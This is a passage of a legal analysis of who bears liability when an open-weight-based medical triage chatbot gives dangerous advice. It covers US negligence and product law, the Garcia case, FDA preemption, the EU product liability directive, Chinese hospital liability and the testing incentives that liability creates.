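The missing test matters more in a negligence claim. The manufacturer might reply that its competitors don't run thousands of emergency cases either, which is useful evidence but not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboat owners were liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Breaching the validation duties in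 device law can also be evidence of negligence.

The patient must then prove that the missing test made a difference. Suppose he argues that the manufacturer should have tested 300 emergencies:

- If the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of emergencies, the test had a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.
- If the rate is 0.1%, the chance was only 26%.
- The chance reaches 50% at a rate of about 0.23%.

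Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a fault appears in fewer than 0.23% of cases, the manufacturer can therefore argue that even a proper 300-case test would probably have missed it. The patient can answer that a reasonable test would have been larger. He must also show that the manufacturer would have fixed the fault, that he would have gone to hospital, and that earlier treatment would have limited the damage.

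Open weights help the injured patient prove some of this. If the manufacturer kept the version it sold, his expert can repeat the conversation hundreds of times and count the dangerous answers. The expert can also put the same question to Meta's original model and the fine-tuned one, which may show whether the fault came from the original model or the fine-tuning. A patient injured by a hosted model may be unable to run these tests because the vendor has already retired it.

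### Whether the assistant is a product

Product liability law developed for physical goods, and US courts disagree about whether it covers software. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. In May 2025 the court allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether they were.

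The court treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check and the human mannerisms the company had programmed into the chatbots. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution protects.

On this reasoning, a filter that failed to recognise chest pain would be a design defect. The advice to wait until Monday is harder to classify, because courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. But the court contrasted the book with aviation charts, which pilots use like a compass, and suggested that software might also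 be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. The triage assistant seems closer to the chart, since its maker sells it to perform a particular task.

The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than the ruling, which was a trial court's preliminary decision and does not bind other courts. The parties settled before trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it. Fortune (2026) adds that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

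### Meta and the component-parts rule

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law, sets out when the supplier of a part is liable for an injury caused by the finished product. The supplier is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in integrating that part into the product and the integration made the product defective. The rule is meant to spare the maker of a general-purpose part from having to check every customer's design.

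Meta took no part in building the triage assistant, so the patient would have to prove that Llama itself was defective. He could show that the original model also told people with chest pain to wait, and that a safer version was feasible in July 2024, when Meta released the model. Meta would reply that a small general-purpose model is not defective merely because it is bad at triage, and that it told builders in the model card to test their applications.

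The closest comparison is the claim against Google in *Garcia*. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public, she had not shown that Google supplied a component. But she also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised computing Google provided. The court found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed.

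Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied having created any component of the app. Garcia's lawyer called it "historic" that a company could be liable for supplying the underlying technology. The part of the ruling about public technology may matter more to a developer of open weights, and it mostly helps Meta. But it doesn't fit Meta's situation exactly, because using a similar technique differs from running the file Meta published. A patient could reasonably argue that the file is a component even if the published research behind it is not.

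An older dispute over jaw implants suggests how Meta and the patient might argue. Vitek made the implants with Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke apart in patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had warned Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996, because Teflon was suitable for many other purposes and DuPont had not designed the implants. Meta could argue much the same about Llama. The patient would answer that Llama generated the advice that injured him, whereas Teflon did not determine how the implant worked.

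He could also claim that Meta was negligent before release. The Florida court found a duty where a company created a foreseeable risk that it could control. Meta could control the risk only until it published the weights, so the claim would have to concern what it failed to test or disclose before then.

The fine-tuner is more exposed to liability than Meta, because it trained the model for medicine and knew that a triage company was buying it. If the original Llama recognised the heart attack and the fine-tuned version did not, the patient has good evidence that the fine-tuner supplied a defective part. If the fine-tuner also helped write the prompt or set up the search, the patient can argue that it substantially participated in the integration.

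### The hospital, and warnings to doctors

US courts usually treat a hospital as a provider of care, not a seller of products, so the patient would have to prove negligence. He could argue that a careful hospital would have tried the assistant on its own patients before putting it on the website. He would have a stronger case if the assistant had sent the hospital a correct alert that nobody read, because the hospital could easily have found that fault.

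The manufacturer might try to pass responsibility to the hospital through the *learned-intermediary rule*, which often lets the maker of a prescription drug or device meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. The rule fits the triage assistant badly because the assistant advises patients directly. It would fit a tool for doctors better, but it would not excuse a design defect, and the manufacturer would still have to give doctors an adequate warning. If the manufacturer never tested the product on patients over 80, it would have difficulty telling doctors how well the product works for them.

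### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Federal law can also block, or *preempt*, a claim under state law. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing requirements that differ from or add to the federal safety requirements for a medical device. Whether the statute blocks a particular claim depends on how the device reached the market.

| Route to market | Effect on the patient's claim |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval | In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims that would have required a device to be safer than the version the FDA approved |
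| 510(k) clearance | In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims to proceed, because clearance compares a device with an older one and is not a full safety review |
| De Novo | The Supreme Court has not decided |
| No FDA review | There is no approval to rely on |

The difference reflects how much the FDA examined. In *Lohr*, the court noted that the agency spent about 1,200 hours on average on a premarket approval, compared with 20 hours on a 510(k) clearance.

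A patient can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking a state duty that matches a federal one. For example, a patient might have a claim if the FDA approved the assistant on condition that its maker repeat the emergency tests after every update, and the maker skipped them. But under *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a patient cannot sue merely because the maker misled the FDA about the tests.

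Supporters of preemption argue that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients, while a jury sees only the person the device injured. That argument is persuasive if the FDA has examined the evidence thoroughly, but preemption also gives manufacturers less reason to test beyond what the agency required. Preemption would not protect the hospital from a claim about its unread alerts, because that claim concerns the hospital's conduct rather than the device's design.

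### Why "as is" does not bind the patient

Meta's licence supplies Llama "as is", but it binds only those who accept it. Meta therefore cannot use it to block an injury claim by the patient, who never agreed to it, but can use it to seek payment from the company that downloaded the model.

The manufacturer might ask patients to accept its own disclaimer before they use the assistant. Under the *Restatement*, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product claim for personal injury. Courts are more likely to enforce an agreement to settle disputes through private arbitration, which could keep the evidence about testing out of open court.

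### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

A pending case closely resembles the example. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice was allegedly mixed with spiritual guidance. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. Because OpenAI made both the model and the product, the case is unlikely to settle what an open-weight developer owes.

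Other cases concern mental health. In February 2026 a judge ordered several lawsuits to be coordinated in the California Superior Court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review reports that there are twelve cases and that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. If the cases reach trial, they could show what a court considers adequate testing.

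In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. But Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) indicates that the ruling depended on parallel cases in state court, so it is not a precedent on whether software is a product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that courts have also rejected a defence based on Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

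State attorneys general are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight such suits from one day in October. These suits can proceed even when no injured person has the money or evidence to sue.

Legislators have moved more slowly. A California law in force since January 2026 (AB 316) stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule could apply to all four parties in the example, but the patient must still prove the rest of his case. Two U.S. senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Supporters argue that liability would give companies more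 reason to prevent harm, but they are mainly concerned about cyberattacks, not bad medical advice.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which settles a question that divides US courts. Liability does not depend on fault. Companies cannot exclude it by contract, so "as is" terms have no effect on the patient in the EU either.

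A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court should consider whether it failed to do so. This applies well to the triage assistant, since recognising emergencies is a large part of its purpose.

#### Who is liable for which part

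The patient can sue the manufacturer for the whole product, including parts it did not make, and can also sue the maker of a defective component. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. Meta could therefore try to show that Llama answered correctly until the manufacturer added a badly written prompt.

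A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the modified version, unless it proves that the damage relates to a part it did not change. If the fine-tuner's training counts as a substantial modification, its best evidence would be a comparison of the model's answers before and after that training. The comparison would help the fine-tuner if both versions told the patient to wait, because the fault then probably came from Meta, and it would help Meta if only the fine-tuned version did.

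Whether bare weights count as software is less certain. The recitals list AI systems as software but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. Meta could argue that a file of numbers is information until somebody adds a program to run it, but that argument looks weak because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and the weights largely determine what the assistant tells patients.

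A hospital that builds its own triage tool can also be a manufacturer, because the directive covers products that an organisation makes for its own use in a commercial activity, which can include a publicly funded service. If the hospital only bought the tool, the patient would normally have to prove fault under national law.

#### Whether free weights are a commercial product

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless the posting is part of a commercial activity. Supplying software for money is commercial. So is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

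| Who supplies the weights | Evidence on commercial activity | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, for Llama 3.1 | No price, but it asks for contact details and restricts very large companies | Commercial |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | No price and a standard open-source licence, but it sells other models | Uncertain |
| A university group, for a free medical model | No price and no related business | Not commercial |
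| The fine-tuner in the example | It sells the model | Commercial |

OpenAI's position depends on whether a court looks at the release alone or at the company's whole business. Under the recitals, free supply can still have a business character, for instance in a sponsoring campaign, which supports the broader view. But legislators wanted to protect open-source work, and if any related business were enough, nearly every release by a company would be commercial.

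According to inno3's *Open Source and AI*, the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not treat posting a model on an open repository as making money from it, but charging for hosting, fine-tuning or access may change that. A court could take the same approach to the directive, but is not required to. A developer that earns money from its model or related services should assume that the directive applies.

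If the developer did not supply the model commercially, the patient cannot claim against the developer under the directive. The manufacturer that built the free model into its product is liable for the model's defects instead. A manufacturer that uses a university's medical model may therefore have to pay all the compensation itself, which gives it an extra reason to test the model thoroughly.

#### What happens when test results are missing

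A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets but can still require disclosure. It can also require the company to compile documents from the evidence it has, though this does not require the company to run new tests.

Three presumptions help the patient, and the company can try to disprove each of them.

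- If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court also presumes a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his injury.

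The presumption about safety rules makes the duties in device law more useful to patients. If the finished assistant was never validated, the patient can argue that the manufacturer broke a mandatory rule and that the court should therefore presume a defect. The patient cannot use this argument against the fine-tuner for skipping its before-and-after comparison, because no EU rule specifically requires one.

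Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when they put the product on the market. The standard is the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, not what the company knew. A manufacturer that skipped an ordinary test with chest-pain cases can't rely on this defence, because the test would have been easy to run. EU countries can also exclude the defence in some cases.

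#### Dates and national laws

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules, which do not mention software, still cover older products. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it could argue that the old rules govern its own liability even if the assistant went on sale in 2027. The patient could reply that each later download is a new supply. If the manufacturer of an older assistant substantially modifies it, the result is a new product, and the manufacturer can no longer rely on the original launch date.

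EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Manufacturers and patients therefore need to check whether the relevant country's new law is in force, and from what date.

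In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people obtain evidence and prove causation, including against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The patient's claim against the hospital therefore still depends on national fault rules, without the new directive's presumptions.

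### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Wang and Zhou argue that under Chinese law, when a hospital installs DeepSeek itself and a patient is misdiagnosed, the hospital and its doctors are more likely to be liable for negligent care than DeepSeek is for a defective product. Their main reason is that the model only assists and a doctor must make the final diagnosis.

According to one analysis, a hospital can be at fault for failing to evaluate and validate the system before use, maintain it, or train staff. A doctor can be at fault for accepting the system's advice without properly checking it. The developer can share liability if flaws in the model's design or training data made it fall below the expected standard. The analysis proposes comparing the model with a "rational algorithm", much as courts compare people with a reasonable person, but acknowledges that this standard is vague.

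No court has tested this analysis. Wang and Zhou found no lawsuit in China over misdiagnosis by medical AI. One widely shared report, about a family claiming 3 million yuan in a Beijing court, turned out to be fake. Wang and Zhou use its invented facts as an exercise. In the fake report, doctors spent less than two minutes on average reviewing AI-written reports. A real hospital with similar records would find it hard to present the doctor's check as a safeguard.

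### Whether the threat of damages makes companies test

In principle, liability gives a company reason to test whenever a test costs less than the damages it would avoid, but a company pays only for injuries that lead to successful claims. Suppose the triage assistant handles 10,000 emergencies a year and gives dangerous advice in 1% of them. Half of those patients wait, and a fifth of those who wait are seriously injured. That makes ten injuries a year, each causing $1 million of harm. A test and the resulting repairs would cost $150,000 and cut the rate of dangerous advice to 0.1%, preventing nine of the injuries.

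The test would prevent $9 million of harm, so it is clearly worth running. But if only 2% of injured patients sue and win, it saves the manufacturer $180,000 in damages. A large company would still run it, but the savings would barely exceed the test's cost. The 2% figure is hypothetical but not unusually low. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

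Now suppose the manufacturer is a start-up with assets of $200,000, which is the most it can lose however many patients it injures. The test reduces its yearly chance of a successful claim from about 18% to 2%, which is worth only about $33,000 to it. If it considered only damages, the start-up would skip the test and risk bankruptcy. The same problem affects a small fine-tuner, and is worse if the fine-tuner gives its model away.

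Insurance can correct this if the insurer asks for test results before setting the premium. Wang and Zhou propose a similar arrangement for China, with premiums based on a system's transparency and record of misdiagnosis. Charging every triage company the same premium would make the problem worse, because careful companies would help pay for the claims against careless ones.

Developers abroad face less risk from a patient's lawsuit. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear a claim against a Japanese maker of tyre valves, even though the valves had reached the state inside other companies' products. A Chinese developer whose weights reached a US hospital through a manufacturer could make a similar argument. A patient who won in a US court might still struggle to collect the money in China. The EU directive lets patients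 sue an importer or a foreign maker's EU representative, but a downloaded model may have neither. In practice the local manufacturer would pay, and it should not count on recovering anything from the developer.

Liability can even discourage testing. If Meta tests Llama on heart attacks, finds a weakness and releases the model anyway, the results could help a patient prove that Meta knew. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its chatbots to support a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker. Because that claim requires actual knowledge, not just carelessness, a company that had never studied the risks would have been harder to sue on that ground.

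The fear that test records could be used against it in court is a poor reason for the manufacturer to avoid testing. Device law requires it to keep those records anyway, and US courts generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. The fear is more realistic for Meta and the fine-tuner, which can often avoid creating such records without breaking any rule. They could reduce the risk by publishing what they find, because a manufacturer that knows about a weakness can add a safeguard, and a developer that disclosed it is harder to accuse of concealment.

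Legislators could also change the incentive directly. Utah's law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers that test a defence against certain claims. A similar rule could protect developers and fine-tuners from punitive damages over a weakness they had tested for and published, while still letting patients claim for their actual losses.
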